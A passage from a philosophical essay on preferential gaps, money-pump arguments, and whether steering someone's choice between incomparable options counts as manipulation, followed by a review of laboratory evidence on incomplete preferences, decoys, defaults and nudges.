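Someone might drop the second principle and say that the rationality of a series is separate from the rationality of the choices in it. Either second choice would be rational by itself, but the series that ends in a swap would still be irrational. Yan asks what the job-seeker should then do when deciding whether to swap. If there is no overall answer, she has conflicting verdicts and no way to settle them. Such conflicts could be everywhere, because every choice completes many series, up to the series of all the choices she has ever made. If the overall answer always follows the assessment of the single choice, the assessment of the series makes no difference to what she should do. If it sometimes follows the assessment of the series, something besides the options in front of her affects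 which she should take, which contradicts the third principle.

Dropping the third principle means requiring her to look back at what she turned down, and Yan rejects that as honouring a sunk cost. Yan therefore rejects the first principle, and tries to explain why it seems true with a two-player game. Neither player has a preference between versions of A and versions of B. One player picks A or B. The other picks "stay", which gives them both what the first player picked, or "switch", which gives them both a slightly worse version of the other thing. If they pick A and "switch", they both get B−, when B and "stay" would have given them B. But neither could have got something she preferred by changing her own choice alone, so Yan sees no irrationality in either.

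Yan then changes the game step by step until only one person is left. The players could be parents with identical preferences choosing for their child. The second player could learn the first player's choice before making her own. Finally, the two players could be one person at two times. None of these changes gives either player a reason to choose differently, so if the players were not irrational, the single person isn't either. Yan concludes that a person can money-pump herself without being any less rational, even though her loss may be unfortunate and she could have avoided it.

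Yan compares this with the prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two players does better by betraying the other, although both would be better off if neither did. But the players' individual gains from betrayal explain why rational people end up badly off, whereas the job-seeker never swaps for something she prefers to what she had. The parents are a closer comparison, and most people would expect two parents who want exactly the same things to agree on a plan first. Yan rules this out by stipulating that the person can't use resolute choice or change her preferences by making a commitment. Many real people can do these things, so the conclusion is easiest to accept for someone who can't. We might at least call anyone else careless for not making a plan.

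Yan's cases also challenge Gustafsson's diagnosis. In the single-souring pump, he blames the job-seeker's first step, which she could have avoided. Each of Yan's cases also includes a swap after the other first choice, so either first choice might lead to a loss, as in the dual-souring pump. If a first choice is irrational whenever permissible later choices could turn it into a loss, she has no rational first choice. Gustafsson could treat this as another reason not to have gaps. Yan can reply that giving up that principle is more plausible than condemning every choice the job-seeker could make between two good jobs.

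### Going on and choosing well

The job-seeker could also say that she doesn't need to pay at the first offer, because she can refuse all four offers and keep job A. Nothing in her preferences counts against any of these refusals. She might take B− at the end, but that is up to her, and people don't usually pay to have a bad option removed when they can easily avoid choosing it.

By her own weights, she may turn down job B even if there is some chance that she would later take B−. Suppose she is considering the third offer and thinks that if she turned down job B, she would take B− with probability p and keep job A otherwise. At a weight of 0.6, job B scores 5.6 and going on averages 6.4 − 1.1p, which is higher as long as p is below 8/11, or about 73 per cent. At a weight of 0.4, job B always scores higher. So unless she thinks it quite likely that she would take B−, she has a gap between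 taking job B and going on, and her usual rule lets her do either. The precaution principle requires her to take job B even if the chance of B− is one in a thousand. That would make sense if she were indifferent between the two jobs, because any risk of a charge would then make taking job B the better choice. But she has a gap between them, and a gap can remain when a small risk is added, just as it can when a small charge is added.

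The same calculation applies to the first offer. Suppose that refusing A− would lead to A−− with some probability and to job B otherwise. She prefers to accept A− only if the chance of A−− is above 11/14, or about 79 per cent. Below that, she may refuse.

She still has to say which premise of Gustafsson's derivation is false. She could deny future-choice independence, as he once did. Or she could deny that giving up job A and then taking A− is always irrational, and say that it is irrational only if she expected to end up with A−. The second option seems better, because it lets her judge her first choice by what she had reason to believe when she made it.

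In a more formal version of this reply, the person considers only outcomes she can still reach. Gustafsson discusses such a policy, called self-regulation, in *Money-Pump Arguments*. A person who follows it avoids any option that might lead, by permissible choices, to an outcome she would not pick if she could choose directly among all those still within reach. She sets the policy aside only when every option has this defect. In the precaution pump, a job-seeker with this policy refuses A− and A−− because job A is still within reach and better. She takes job B at the third offer because going on might lead her to B−. She ends up with job B and pays nothing.

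Gustafsson considers self-regulation as a defence of cyclic preferences, but rejects it because the arguments for backward induction still apply to people who use it. He says this objection holds for all the pumps in his overall case. At the second offer, for instance, the job-seeker knows that she would take job B next, so it is unclear why she should refuse A−− because it is worse than job A, which she won't get. This is a fair criticism of the policy, but his proof that she must accept the first offer uses the precaution principle, so it has less force against her than against the professor. Self-regulation also protects her less than looking back does. In the dual-souring pump, both routes might lead to a charge, so the policy can't help her choose between them, and she may still take the worse contract afterwards.

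### The person who ends up with A−

Suppose the job-seeker gave up job A, knowing what came next, and then took A−. According to all the replies, she would have been better off keeping job A, but they differ on whether she made a mistake and, if so, at which step.

| View | Was she irrational? | Where the fault lies |
|---|---|---|
| Gustafsson's | Yes, and she would have been even if she had taken job B | In giving up job A |
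| Looking back is a requirement | Yes | In taking A− after refusing job A |
| Looking back is only a policy | Not for that reason alone | In departing from her policy, if she had one |
| Yan's | No | Nowhere |
| She may go on and choose well | Only if she expected to take A− | In giving up job A with that expectation, or else in a poor prediction |

Gustafsson's verdict is hardest to accept when she takes job B. She has then exchanged one job for another that she likes no less, and paid nothing, yet he counts her first step as irrational because of a contract she didn't sign. If looking back is a requirement, it is more natural to place the mistake in taking A−, the choice that actually brings the charge. But she doesn't rank A− against B, and someone who had never held job A could make the same choice without fault.

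A defender of gaps does best to combine the last three rows. The job-seeker loses nothing by adopting the look-back policy, and if she has good reason to expect that she will follow it, she can give up job A without being irrational. If she then takes A− on a whim, she breaks a sensible policy but doesn't act against any preference. This is lenient towards someone who has ended up with a worse job than one she could have kept, and anyone who finds it too lenient will return to Gustafsson's premises. But even Gustafsson doesn't suppose that her preferences changed along the way. His decision trees hold them fixed, so she prefers job A to A− from the time she gives up the first contract until after she signs the last.

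## What a coherence standard says about steering one choice

Someone could lead the job-seeker all the way to A− without changing any of her preferences. Her careers adviser only talked about job A first and left its contract on top of the pile, and she signed it. She doesn't rank A below the other job. If he still manipulated her desires, he must have affected them, or tried to. Philosophers who think that manipulators lead people away from an ideal have an account of what that effect could be.

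### Falling short of an ideal

Noggle (1996), in *Manipulative Actions*, begins with eight cases that seem manipulative but otherwise differ widely. In one, a swindler poses as a policeman. In another, a grown man sulks until his friend gives in. In a third, the psychologist B. F. Skinner's students pay attention to him only when he steps towards the door, until he is lecturing from the hallway. Several cases involve no lie. Noggle defines acting manipulatively as trying to make another person's beliefs, desires or emotions fall further short of their ideals than they already do, and all eight cases fit this definition.

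A person should attend to a belief if and only if it is true and relevant to her situation. Her emotions should draw her attention to what is important in the circumstances, and her desires should conform to her beliefs about what she has most reason to do. Skinner's students made him want to stand by the door without convincing him that he had a reason to. When Satan reminds the fasting Christ that he could turn stones into bread, he tries to make Christ's desire to eat stronger than his desire to do what he believes he has most reason to do.

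Whether an influence is manipulative depends on the direction in which the influencer means to move someone, not on the method. Noggle calls it therapy when a psychologist uses conditioning to bring a patient's desires into line with the patient's beliefs about his reasons, even though Skinner's students used the same technique.

Barnhill's version of the definition adds a condition about self-interest, which can only reduce the number of acts that count as manipulative. It also raises the question of what is good for the person, which the 1996 definition does not.

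Nagging and peer pressure are hard to fit under either definition because they don't obviously give anyone a faulty belief, desire or emotion. Noggle (2020) proposes in *Pressure, trickery, and a unified account of manipulation* that manipulative pressure works only if the person acts akratically, against her own judgement of what is best. Noggle (2025) develops this idea in *Manipulation* into the Mistake Account, which defines manipulation as influence that works by introducing a mistake into someone's mental states or processes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Shlomo Cohen's discussion of the claim about akrasia and leaves open whether it is convincing.

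Preferential gaps give a reason to doubt that manipulative pressure requires akrasia. Suppose the adviser phones the job-seeker every evening until she signs for job A. The calls make holding out for job B slightly worse, so he has changed her options as well as steered her. But because she has a preferential gap, a change that small still leaves her preferring neither job. She can give in without ever having judged that job B was better, so she doesn't act akratically. Either his nagging isn't manipulative, or pressure can be manipulative without akrasia.

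### From beliefs about reasons to coherence

Noggle's ideal for desire is already close to coherence. It compares a person's desires with her own beliefs, which may be wrong. If a man thinks he has most reason to spend his savings on lottery tickets, and wants to do so more than anything else, his desire meets the ideal.

A purely structural ideal is narrower, to a degree that depends on which attitudes have to fit together. If only preferences have to fit together, Skinner's students did nothing wrong to his desires, because he could rank every spot in the lecture room without a gap or a cycle. His desire to stand by the door clashes only with his beliefs about what he has reason to do. A coherence standard that counts conditioning as manipulation therefore has to cover those beliefs too.

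Even then, a coherence standard differs from Noggle's ideal, which requires desires to follow beliefs. Coherence requires only that the two fit, which they also do if beliefs follow desires. Suppose the students condition Skinner to want the doorway and then persuade him that the acoustics are better there. He is now as coherent as he was at the start. If the students know the acoustics are no better, they have violated the ideal for belief, but a standard that requires only coherence gives no ground for objecting to the state he ends up in.

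The coherence standard still covers some clear cases of manipulation. A waiter who tempts a dieter with the dessert trolley tries to make the dieter's desire for dessert stronger than the dieter's own judgement supports. A dean who flattered a professor into circular preferences, and then charged him 20 dollars for each switch, would also count as manipulating him.

### Judging influence without judging what is good

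The coherence standard appeals to people who want to identify manipulation without deciding how others should live. The adviser and the job-seeker may disagree about how much income matters. If manipulating her meant moving her away from what is good for her, he could always say that she undervalues money and that he was helping. Anyone who objected would have to argue with him about how much money matters. Under the coherence standard, they can object without settling that question.

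The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a related difficulty for the view that manipulators interfere with people's responses to reasons. Reasons may be objective or subjective, moral or prudential, and the view is hard to assess until its supporters say which kind they mean. Werner (2024), in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*, notes that Noggle's definition avoids difficult debates about autonomy, freedom and practical rationality. The coherence standard avoids only some of these debates, because the dispute over whether a preferential gap is coherent is about practical rationality.

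Some writers on AI want a formal standard for a practical reason. The essay *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* expresses the hope of defining manipulation precisely enough that an AI system couldn't exploit loopholes in the definition.

### An argument that clears the adviser

Applied to the adviser, the coherence standard leads to an argument with four premises:

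1. Influence on someone's desires is manipulative only if it aims to make her desires or preferences less coherent.
2. A preferential gap is coherent.
3. Choosing either option across a gap is coherent.
4. Coming to prefer the option one has chosen is coherent too.

If all four premises are true, an adviser who steers a single choice between options the job-seeker cannot rank moves her from one coherent state to another. If that is all he aims to do, he doesn't manipulate her desires. Barnhill's condition about self-interest would not change this result, because it is a further requirement for manipulation and the adviser already fails to meet the one in premise 1.

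This argument differs from the more familiar defence that the adviser had to mention one of the jobs first. Noggle (2021), in *Manipulation in Politics*, discusses the political scientist William Riker's version of that defence. The chairperson of an aviation club arranged a series of votes on which planes to lease so that his preferred outcome would win. Riker saw nothing wrong with this, because different voting procedures would have produced different winners. The club therefore had no single preference for the chairperson to override, and there was no neutral procedure he could have used. Noggle finds this defence less convincing for electoral districts, because even if there is no uniquely correct way to draw them, some ways leave groups of voters without fair representation.

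The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a similar point. Jones can't avoid bumping into people in a crowded subway car, but this doesn't entitle him to bump a rival for a job out the door just before it closes. So the adviser can't clear himself merely by pointing out that no order is neutral. The four-premise argument relies instead on the claim that nothing the adviser aims at would be a fault in the job-seeker's desires.

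### If gaps are irrational, steering looks like help

Gustafsson and others who think that rationality requires Completeness reject premise 2. By a coherence standard, they should judge the adviser more leniently than people who accept the premise do, even though they think he takes advantage of a defect in the job-seeker's preferences. If the gap in her preferences makes her incoherent, then an adviser who gets her to prefer job A has removed some of the incoherence. On Noggle's definition, manipulators try to move people further from an ideal, but this adviser has moved her closer to one, like the psychologist who uses conditioning as therapy.

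The adviser's defence therefore doesn't depend on premise 2. Closing a gap in her preferences leaves her no less coherent if gaps are coherent, and makes her more coherent if they aren't. If he wants only her signature and leaves her preferences alone, her coherence doesn't change.

But the adviser has helped her only in the sense of making her preferences more complete. Ranking either job first would do that, even if the job made her miserable, so a rival adviser who steered her towards job B would have helped her just as much.

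The result is even stranger when someone creates a gap in another person's preferences. Suppose the job-seeker's sister clearly prefers job A until a friend reminds her how much she enjoys her free evenings. She no longer knows which job she prefers. If rationality requires Completeness, and the friend meant to unsettle her, then he aimed to make her less coherent. He therefore meets the condition in premise 1, although he only reminded her of something true and relevant. The adviser who wanted his commission does not meet it.

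The friend could reply that he wanted her to think again and reach a better-considered ranking. Noggle discusses influence of this kind, which leads someone into a worse state on the way to a better one. He still classes it as manipulative, but allows that it may sometimes be the only way to reach the better state. Someone who finds it absurd to call the friend even a benevolent manipulator has a reason to doubt that coherence is the right ideal, or that coherence includes Completeness.

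### Signing without a preference

Even Gustafsson, the main critic of gaps, supports premise 3, that she can coherently choose either job. His precaution principle lets her take either one when she chooses directly between them. The doubt comes from philosophers such as Chang, who think a choice can be justified only if the options are comparable. On this view, if the two jobs are incomparable, she can't justify signing either contract.

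A choice can be unjustified without being incoherent. She may lack sufficient reason to sign for job A and still have no conflicting attitudes. Even if we count the lack of justification as incoherence, signing either contract would be equally incoherent, so the adviser doesn't make her more incoherent by steering her from job B to job A. He could do that only if she would otherwise have done something she could justify, such as waiting for a third offer.

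A clearer exception arises if she has resolved to sign only a contract that she prefers to every alternative, and has told the adviser so. If he gets her to sign for job A while she still prefers neither job, she acts against her resolution. His plan requires this, so he aims to make her incoherent, even though the gap in her preferences is not itself incoherent. Premise 3 therefore holds only for people who are willing to choose without a preference, and careful people often aren't, at least when the choice is as important as a career.

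### Coming to prefer what one signed for

If the adviser also wants her to prefer job A, premise 4 matters. For the job-seeker to close the gap between the jobs consistently, transitivity requires her to close two other gaps as well. She prefers job A with a 0.3-point bonus to job A, so if she comes to prefer job A to job B, she must also prefer job A with the bonus to job B. And since she prefers job B to B−, which is job B with a 0.3-point charge, she must also prefer job A to B−.

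An adviser who planted a preference for job A over job B, but left those other two gaps open, would therefore make her preferences intransitive. That would be an odd goal, and most people who come to prefer job A to job B will also prefer job A with a bonus to job B.

Noggle's ideal for desire raises a more serious difficulty. Before she signed, the job-seeker did not believe that she had most reason to take job A. If a preference is rational only when such a belief supports it, and she comes to prefer job A without the belief, she falls short of the ideal. On a more lenient reading, a preference only has to be consistent with her beliefs about her reasons.

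The lenient reading fits everyday preferences better. Someone who thinks two films equally good may feel like seeing one of them tonight, and it would be odd to call that irrational. Rabinowicz's account of parity is similarly lenient, since it allows a person to rationally prefer either of two options that are on a par. But even on this reading, it matters how she comes to prefer job A. If she narrows her range of weights until job A scores higher on all of them, her preference fits her view of what matters. If she prefers job A while still accepting the whole range, her preference goes against some of the weights she accepts. An adviser who wanted to leave her in that position would be more like Skinner's students than one who wanted her to change her mind about income.

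Changing her beliefs can also be manipulative. Suppose the adviser knows the jobs are on a par but intentionally leads her to conclude that job A is better. Her preference for job A then fits her belief, but the belief is false. He has manipulated her according to the ideal for belief, even though he hasn't manipulated her desires.

### Does a manipulator aim at a fault?

Premise 1 makes manipulation depend on what the influencer aims at. Klenk asks in *Interpersonal Manipulation* whether a manipulator must aim to give someone a faulty mental state or only a particular one. His example is a school cafeteria manager who puts healthy food where students are likely to take it. The manager wants them to eat it but doesn't care whether they choose it for good reasons.

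Hardly any manipulators want incoherence for its own sake, so Premise 1 is more plausible if a person also counts as aiming at incoherence when his plan relies on it. The waiter with the dessert trolley wants to sell a dessert, but his plan relies on incoherence because he is counting on the dieter to want the dessert more than she thinks she should. The careers adviser still does not meet the condition on this reading, because he can get the signature he wants from a job-seeker whose attitudes are perfectly coherent.

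Other cases suggest that manipulation needs no fault in the target. *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?* (Gorin 2014) questions the common view that manipulators must bypass or subvert people's rational capacities. Klenk builds on this with a politician who cares nothing for the environment but finds that voters do. She gives them good arguments for protecting it, and they elect her. Klenk calls this manipulation, although the voters respond sensibly to her arguments. Noggle could answer that she probably also wants them to believe, falsely, that she shares their concern. She would then be manipulating their beliefs, so the case wouldn't refute a premise about desires. The case would count more strongly against premise 1 if the voters knew she was indifferent and she still seemed manipulative.

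Some philosophers reject premise 1 because they define manipulation as influence that fails to track reasons, is hidden, or comes from someone who doesn't care whether it reveals any reasons. The Mistake Account is also broader than the coherence standard, since it covers mistakes in how a person decides. The job-seeker makes such a mistake if she treats a contract's position in the pile as evidence that the job is better, even if all her preferences are coherent. If she knows the position means nothing and lets it decide for her as a coin toss would, it is harder to say what her mistake is.

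### Whose ideal counts

Noggle considers whether the ideal should be objective, what the target thinks ideal for herself, or what the influencer thinks ideal for her. He chooses the influencer's view because manipulation then works like lying. Someone who says what he believes to be false is lying even if it turns out to be true, while someone who sincerely preaches that the earth is flat is not. This choice also means the influencer can always tell whether he is acting manipulatively.

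A coherence standard makes the verdict in cases of preferential gaps depend on the adviser's theory of rationality. Suppose four advisers use the same methods to make the job-seeker prefer job A without changing her mind about what she has most reason to do.

| The adviser's view of rational preference | What he thinks he is doing to her coherence | Verdict by his own ideal |
|---|---|---|
| Gaps are coherent, and she may close them as she likes | Leaving it unchanged | Not manipulative |
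| Rational preferences must be complete | Increasing it | Help |
| Every preference needs a belief about reasons behind it | Reducing it | Meets the condition for manipulation |
| He has never thought about it | Nothing in particular | Not manipulative |

An adviser who believes that every preference needs a reason could read *Money-Pump Arguments*, decide that having a complete ranking matters more, and then see the same steering as a way of helping people.

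Noggle accepts verdicts of this kind. When Gillian Brock raised the case of a sincere advertiser who persuades people by non-rational means, he answered that the advertiser's sincerity makes the influence non-manipulative, though it may still be wrong for other reasons. Werner argues that an account centred on the influencer can't ignore whether the influencer's view of the ideal is valid, and proposes that the influencer would have to identify to some extent with the person he influences. An adviser who had tried to see the choice as the job-seeker sees it would at least have noticed if she wanted to hold out for a reason.

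Shared responsibility creates another problem, which Noggle raises about political advertisements that dozens of people produce. It is unclear whose theory of rationality determines whether the steering was manipulative if a manager at the careers agency designed the commission scheme, a colleague chose the order of the contracts and the adviser only read from a script.

Judging the adviser by the target's own view of the ideal would also give different verdicts on the same conduct. He would manipulate a job-seeker who thinks that preferences need reasons, but not her sister if the sister thinks they don't. With an objective ideal, the verdict would depend on which theory of rational preference is true, regardless of what the adviser had read. He would not count as manipulative if gaps in preferences are coherent and people may close them without a new reason, or if rationality requires Completeness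 and any consistent ranking will do. He might count as manipulative only if rationality requires a belief about reasons behind every preference. An objective ideal gives up the parallel with lying, but it is easier to defend here than an ideal that changes with the adviser's reading.

### An adviser who lies about job B

Suppose the adviser instead tells the job-seeker, falsely, that job B involves regular weekend work. She lowers job B's score for free time from 8 to 5. Job A now scores higher by 1 point at a weight of 0.4 and by 2 points at a weight of 0.6, so she prefers it at every weight she accepts. She can now rank the two jobs, and her new preference is consistent with her beliefs about them.

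By the coherence standard for desires, he has done nothing wrong to her preference, but by the ideal for belief he has manipulated her, since he tried to make her believe something he knew to be false. This doesn't depend on his theory of preference or on whether gaps are rational. The same would be true if she had started out indifferent or had slightly preferred job B.

The ideal for belief also covers methods that fall short of lying. In one of Noggle's eight cases, a charity collects money for a good cause without mentioning how much of it goes on salaries. Noggle counts this as manipulative because the charity keeps donors from attending to something relevant. The adviser does the same if he hides his commission because he thinks it would make her discount his advice. He also does it if he believes that salaries and working hours matter equally but spends forty minutes on salaries and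 two on hours so that she will have little chance to think about her evenings.

His defence is strongest if he discloses the commission, gives both jobs equal time and steers her only by presenting job A first. The order may then do no more than tip her towards signing for one job. But it might also make her think more about income, or give it more weight than she otherwise would, and an adviser who intended those effects would be more blameworthy.

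## Experiments on people without a settled preference

For an adviser to steer people only by presenting job A first, some of them must have gaps in their preferences, and the order of two contracts must be enough to sway their choice. Economists have looked for such gaps in the laboratory, mostly with gambles and small goods. Research on how presentation changes choices is largely separate, and researchers in that area rarely check which participants had gaps to begin with.

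### How to detect a gap

A choice alone can't show that a person's preferences are incomplete. Danan (2005) points out in *Towards a Positive Economic Theory of Indecisiveness* that a person who has to take one of two options will take one, and that someone with complete preferences could have taken the same one. Experimenters therefore change the options slightly or give people something to do besides choosing.

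One method turns the small improvement test into an experiment. Suppose a participant chooses a gamble over a mug, and later chooses the mug over the same gamble with 50 pence added. If she had been indifferent at first, the extra 50 pence should have led her to choose the gamble again. But she may not have noticed or cared about the difference. Duffy and Smith (2024), in *The random thickness of indifference*, study this possibility with judgements of line length. Indifference is "thick" if it survives small changes, and thick indifference looks like a gap in her preferences. An experimenter can at least check that the participant chooses the gamble with the extra 50 pence over the same gamble without it.

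Another method lets people pay to postpone a choice. Danan assumes that a person is undecided between two options if and only if she would rather postpone the choice than commit to either now. Danan and Ziegelmeyer (2006), in *Are preferences complete?*, built an experiment on this assumption. They recruited people for two sessions and offered them choices between a sure gain and a lottery with two equally likely gains. Participants could commit at once for a small bonus or wait until the second session. An indifferent person would take the bonus. Enough people gave it up for Danan and Ziegelmeyer to conclude that preferences were "significantly incomplete".

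People may also pay to wait because they like to keep their options open or expect their tastes to change. And the method can miss gaps in preference like the job-seeker's. She has thought about the two jobs at length, and if she expects that she still couldn't rank them after another week of thinking, she has no reason to pay for it.

Another method is to let people randomise. In *Revealed preferences under uncertainty*, Cettolin and Riedl found that about half of their participants made choices inconsistent with having complete preferences that satisfy Certainty Independence, roughly the axiom that mixing two options with the same sure thing leaves their ranking unchanged. These participants may have had incomplete preferences or may only have violated the axiom, so a second experiment measured what people would pay to randomise. Someone who randomises as a hedge benefits from it and should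 be willing to pay, so Cettolin and Riedl took unwillingness to pay anything as a sign of incomplete preferences.

### How common gaps are

In *Revealed Incomplete Preferences*, Nielsen and Rigotti (2022) let people say that they didn't know how they ranked two options. They asked 639 people online to compare gambles on whether a dictionary's word of the day would be a verb. One gamble paid $11 for a verb and $9 otherwise, and another paid $2 for a verb and $14 otherwise. Participants could rank either gamble higher, rank them exactly the same, or say they didn't know. To encourage honest answers, Nielsen and Rigotti used the rankings to estimate each person's tastes, and based some of the payments on what the estimate predicted that person would choose. They left every "don't know" out of the estimate.

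Thirty-nine per cent of participants said "don't know" at least once, but they did so in only about 3 per cent of comparisons. They didn't seem to mean that they were indifferent. When participants compared a gamble with itself, 93 per cent ranked the two the same and fewer than 1 per cent said they didn't know. They also tended to report indifference between gambles with similar payoffs, and to say "don't know" when the payoffs were very different.

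The job-seeker has a gap because she hasn't settled how much income matters, not because she lacks facts about the jobs. Most of the gaps in this experiment seem to have the same cause. When Nielsen and Rigotti told new participants the exact odds, 37 per cent still reported a gap at least once. Hiding some of the payoffs, or writing them as needlessly complicated sums, raised the figure to 76 per cent in another group of 200 people.

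Three per cent of comparisons is a small share, but these gambles differed only in amounts of money and their probabilities. Careers differ in many more ways, so gaps in people's preferences between them are probably more common, although this experiment doesn't test that. Results also depend heavily on the method. In the earlier studies that Nielsen and Rigotti review, the share of participants who showed some indecision ranges from about 10 to 87 per cent.

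Gerasimou (2026), in *Eliciting and Distinguishing Between Weak and Incomplete Preferences*, used goods instead of gambles. In the experiment, 282 people in St Andrews chose from 50 menus of paired gift cards, and they could select several pairs to show that they would be happy with any of them. Half of the participants could also decline to choose. At the end, the computer drew one menu for each person. Anyone who had declined to choose from that menu now had to choose and lost 30 pence of an initial £2.40, while anyone who switched away from an earlier choice lost £1.20. Utility maximisation with complete preferences best explained 33 per cent of participants, and incomplete preferences best explained 22 per cent. None of the models fitted the remaining 45 per cent well.

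People also choose less consistently when they have to choose, as Costa-Gomes, Cueva and colleagues found in *Choice, deferral, and consistency*, using real goods and a paid delay. In Nielsen and Rigotti's experiment, 4.0 per cent of choices violated transitivity when participants had to pick a gamble. When they could also report indifference or a gap, 1.7 per cent of their strict preferences violated it. Including violations that involve indifference, the figure was 3.3 per cent of answers. Gaps can produce such violations without any cycle in a person's preferences. For example, the job-seeker might take job A with the 0.3-point charge over job B, and job B over job A without the charge.

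*Difficult Decisions* (Halevy, Walker-Jones and Zrill, 2025) reports an experiment in which 218 people bet on which of two shapes was larger. They could choose a bet themselves or let chance choose it, with probabilities they set. They also stated what chance of winning would make a lottery as attractive as each bet, and could give a range instead of a single figure. Participants randomised in 63 per cent of rounds. In 32 per cent of those rounds, they valued both bets at exactly a 50 per cent chance of winning, which looks like indifference. Another 38 per cent could be hedging, because a fair coin flip between the two bets guarantees an even chance of winning. The remaining 30 per cent fitted neither explanation, and Halevy and colleagues attribute them to incomplete preferences.

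One shape was always larger and everyone wanted to win, so one bet was always better and the participants' gaps came from ignorance. But how much people knew doesn't fully explain who had a gap. Halevy and colleagues included a pair of squares and a pair of rectangles with almost the same areas, and participants picked the larger shape about equally often (58 and 55 per cent of the time). Half of them valued both bets on the squares at exactly one half, but only 18 per cent did so for the rectangles, where 54 per cent gave a range for at least one bet. Comparing two squares takes one measurement, but comparing two rectangles means weighing height against width, much as the job-seeker weighs income against free time.

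### Decoys, defaults and menus

A decoy is an option that is clearly worse than one of the others but not clearly worse than the rest. Itamar Simonson and Amos Tversky describe an example in *Choice in Context* (1992). They offered people 6 dollars or an elegant pen, and 36 per cent took the pen. They offered a different group the same options plus a less attractive pen. Only 2 per cent took the less attractive pen, but 46 per cent took the elegant one.

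In *The Limits of Attraction* (2014), Shane Frederick, Leonard Lee and Ernest Baskin found that decoys often worked when experimenters described products with numbers, but rarely when people saw pictures of the products or tried them. When an adviser compares salaries and hours on paper, the conditions are closer to those in which decoys worked.

In the best-known experiment on defaults, reported in *Do Defaults Save Lives?* (2003), Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein asked 161 people online to imagine that they had just moved to a new state. If the state treated them as non-donors unless they signed up, 42 per cent chose to be organ donors. If it treated them as donors unless they opted out, 82 per cent stayed donors. When there was no default, 79 per cent chose to donate, so most of the difference between the two defaults came from the non-donor default lowering the rate. We can't tell from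 these figures whether that default swayed people without a settled preference or stopped people who leaned towards donating from choosing to do so. The choices were also hypothetical.

Grouping the options on a menu can also change what people choose. *Partitioning Menus to Nudge Single-item Choice*, by Tannenbaum, Fox and Goldstein, reports an experiment in which 299 people picked a film, a book, a magazine subscription and a charity, knowing that some of them would receive one of their choices. Each menu listed three items separately and put three others together on one line, such as "an animal-based charity: your choice of either" followed by three names. When the animal charities had separate lines, 85 per cent of people chose one of them, compared with 53 per cent when they shared a line. Across all four menus, listing a group's items separately raised the group's share of choices by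 36 percentage points.

In later experiments, Tannenbaum and colleagues found evidence that people treat the layout as a sign of what others usually choose. If the job-seeker reads the adviser's pile the same way, the order not only breaks a tie but may also lead her to think that most people in her position accept the contract on top. If they don't, the adviser has given her a false belief.

Published averages probably exaggerate the effect of nudges. Stephanie Mertens and colleagues, in *The effectiveness of nudging* (2022), combined more than 200 studies and found an average effect of 0.43 standard deviations. But studies that find an effect are more likely to be published. Maximilian Maier and colleagues corrected for this in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias* (2022) and estimated an average of only 0.04. The studies cover very different nudges, so some may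 still work well, but the corrected average gives no reason to expect much from a nudge chosen at random.

### Do hard trade-offs make people easier to move?

Presentation plausibly matters most when options are hard to compare. *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity* (Shubatt and Yang, 2024) presents a model that predicts this for decoys. A phone plan that costs $10.95 a month and $4.45 per gigabyte is easy to compare with one that costs $11 a month and $3.45 per gigabyte, which is better for almost anyone. The first plan is much harder to compare with one that costs $32 a month and $1.60 per gigabyte. In the paper's experiments, people chose the worse option, or chose inconsistently between the same two options, more than four times as often in the hardest comparisons as in the easiest.

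In the model, a person has complete preferences but only a rough idea of how the options compare. Suppose she can't tell whether job A or job B is better for her, and the adviser adds A−, the version of job A with a charge. She can see at once that job A is better than A−. This raises her estimate of job A but not of job B, so she becomes more likely to choose job A. She wouldn't need this hint if she could easily compare the two jobs.

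Shubatt and Yang's experiments test errors, inconsistency and the prices people put on options, but not decoys. The experiments on pens, organ donation and menus didn't first establish which participants had a gap in their preferences. A better test would use Nielsen and Rigotti's "don't know" answer to find the pairs each person can't rank, then check whether a decoy shifts her choices more on those pairs than on others.

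### What a decoy reversal shows

Suppose the adviser offers jobs A, B and A−, and the job-seeker chooses A. On another day he offers A, B and B−, which is B with a 0.3-point charge, and she chooses B. Each time she has picked the job that the decoy makes look better by comparison.

If she had complete strict preferences, these choices would be inconsistent. Choosing job A on the first day would mean that she prefers it to job B, and choosing job B on the second would mean the reverse.

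If she has a gap between job A and job B, neither choice goes against a preference. She prefers job A to A− and job B to B−, but has no preference between job A and job B. In both menus, only the decoy is worse than something else on offer. She may therefore take either job A or job B under the rule economists call undominated choice, which permits any option that isn't worse than another available one. By the coherence standard, an adviser who adds a decoy and wants only her signature isn't relying on any incoherence in her preferences.

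But a gap doesn't explain why decoys push choices in one direction. The same rule would have let her choose job B on the first day and job A on the second. If people with gaps picked at random, decoys would make no difference on average, so something else must influence their choices. They might, for example, choose between unbeaten options by taking the one that clearly beats another. The job-seeker could do this without violating any of her preferences, although anyone who knew about it could use it to steer her.

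Undominated choice also permits only some reversals. If she took A− while job A was available, she would act against her preference for avoiding the charge. And if she preferred job B at every weight she accepts, signing for job A because of a decoy would be a mistake.

Indifference would make the two choices just as coherent, since a person who likes two jobs equally may take one today and the other tomorrow. The small improvement test can help distinguish indifference from an incomplete preference. If job A came with a 0.3-point bonus on the second day and she still chose job B, ordinary indifference couldn't explain it, though a slip or a change of mind between the two days could.

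| Explanation | Why she switches | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Gap | She ranks neither job above the other, so she may take either | A small bonus on either job always decides her choice |
| Indifference | The jobs tie, and the decoy breaks the tie | She switches even when it means giving up a small bonus |
| Noise | She ranks the jobs but sometimes picks the wrong one | She always gives the same answer to the same menu |
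| Ignorance | One job is better for her, and she takes the decoy as a clue | She still switches when she has all the facts |

In practice these tests are rarely so clean, because noise is common even in simple choices. Nielsen and Rigotti's participants could say that they didn't know which of two gambles they preferred. When they stated a strict preference instead, it contradicted their forced choice between the same gambles 14 per cent of the time. This happened most often with pairs that other participants said they couldn't rank, so some of the contradictions may reflect gaps in people's preferences that they don't know they have. If every contradiction counted as such a gap, 98 per cent of participants would have incomplete preferences. But people also make more mistakes when a comparison is hard, which would produce the same pattern.

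Letting people select several options doesn't fully separate indifference from gaps either. In Gerasimou's account of undominated choice, an indifferent person always selects or rejects two items together, while someone with a gap may select one from one menu and the other from another. But a person with a gap could happen to select both every time. Gerasimou points out that any choices that fit a mixture of indifference and gaps under this rule would fit equally well if every indifference were replaced by a gap.

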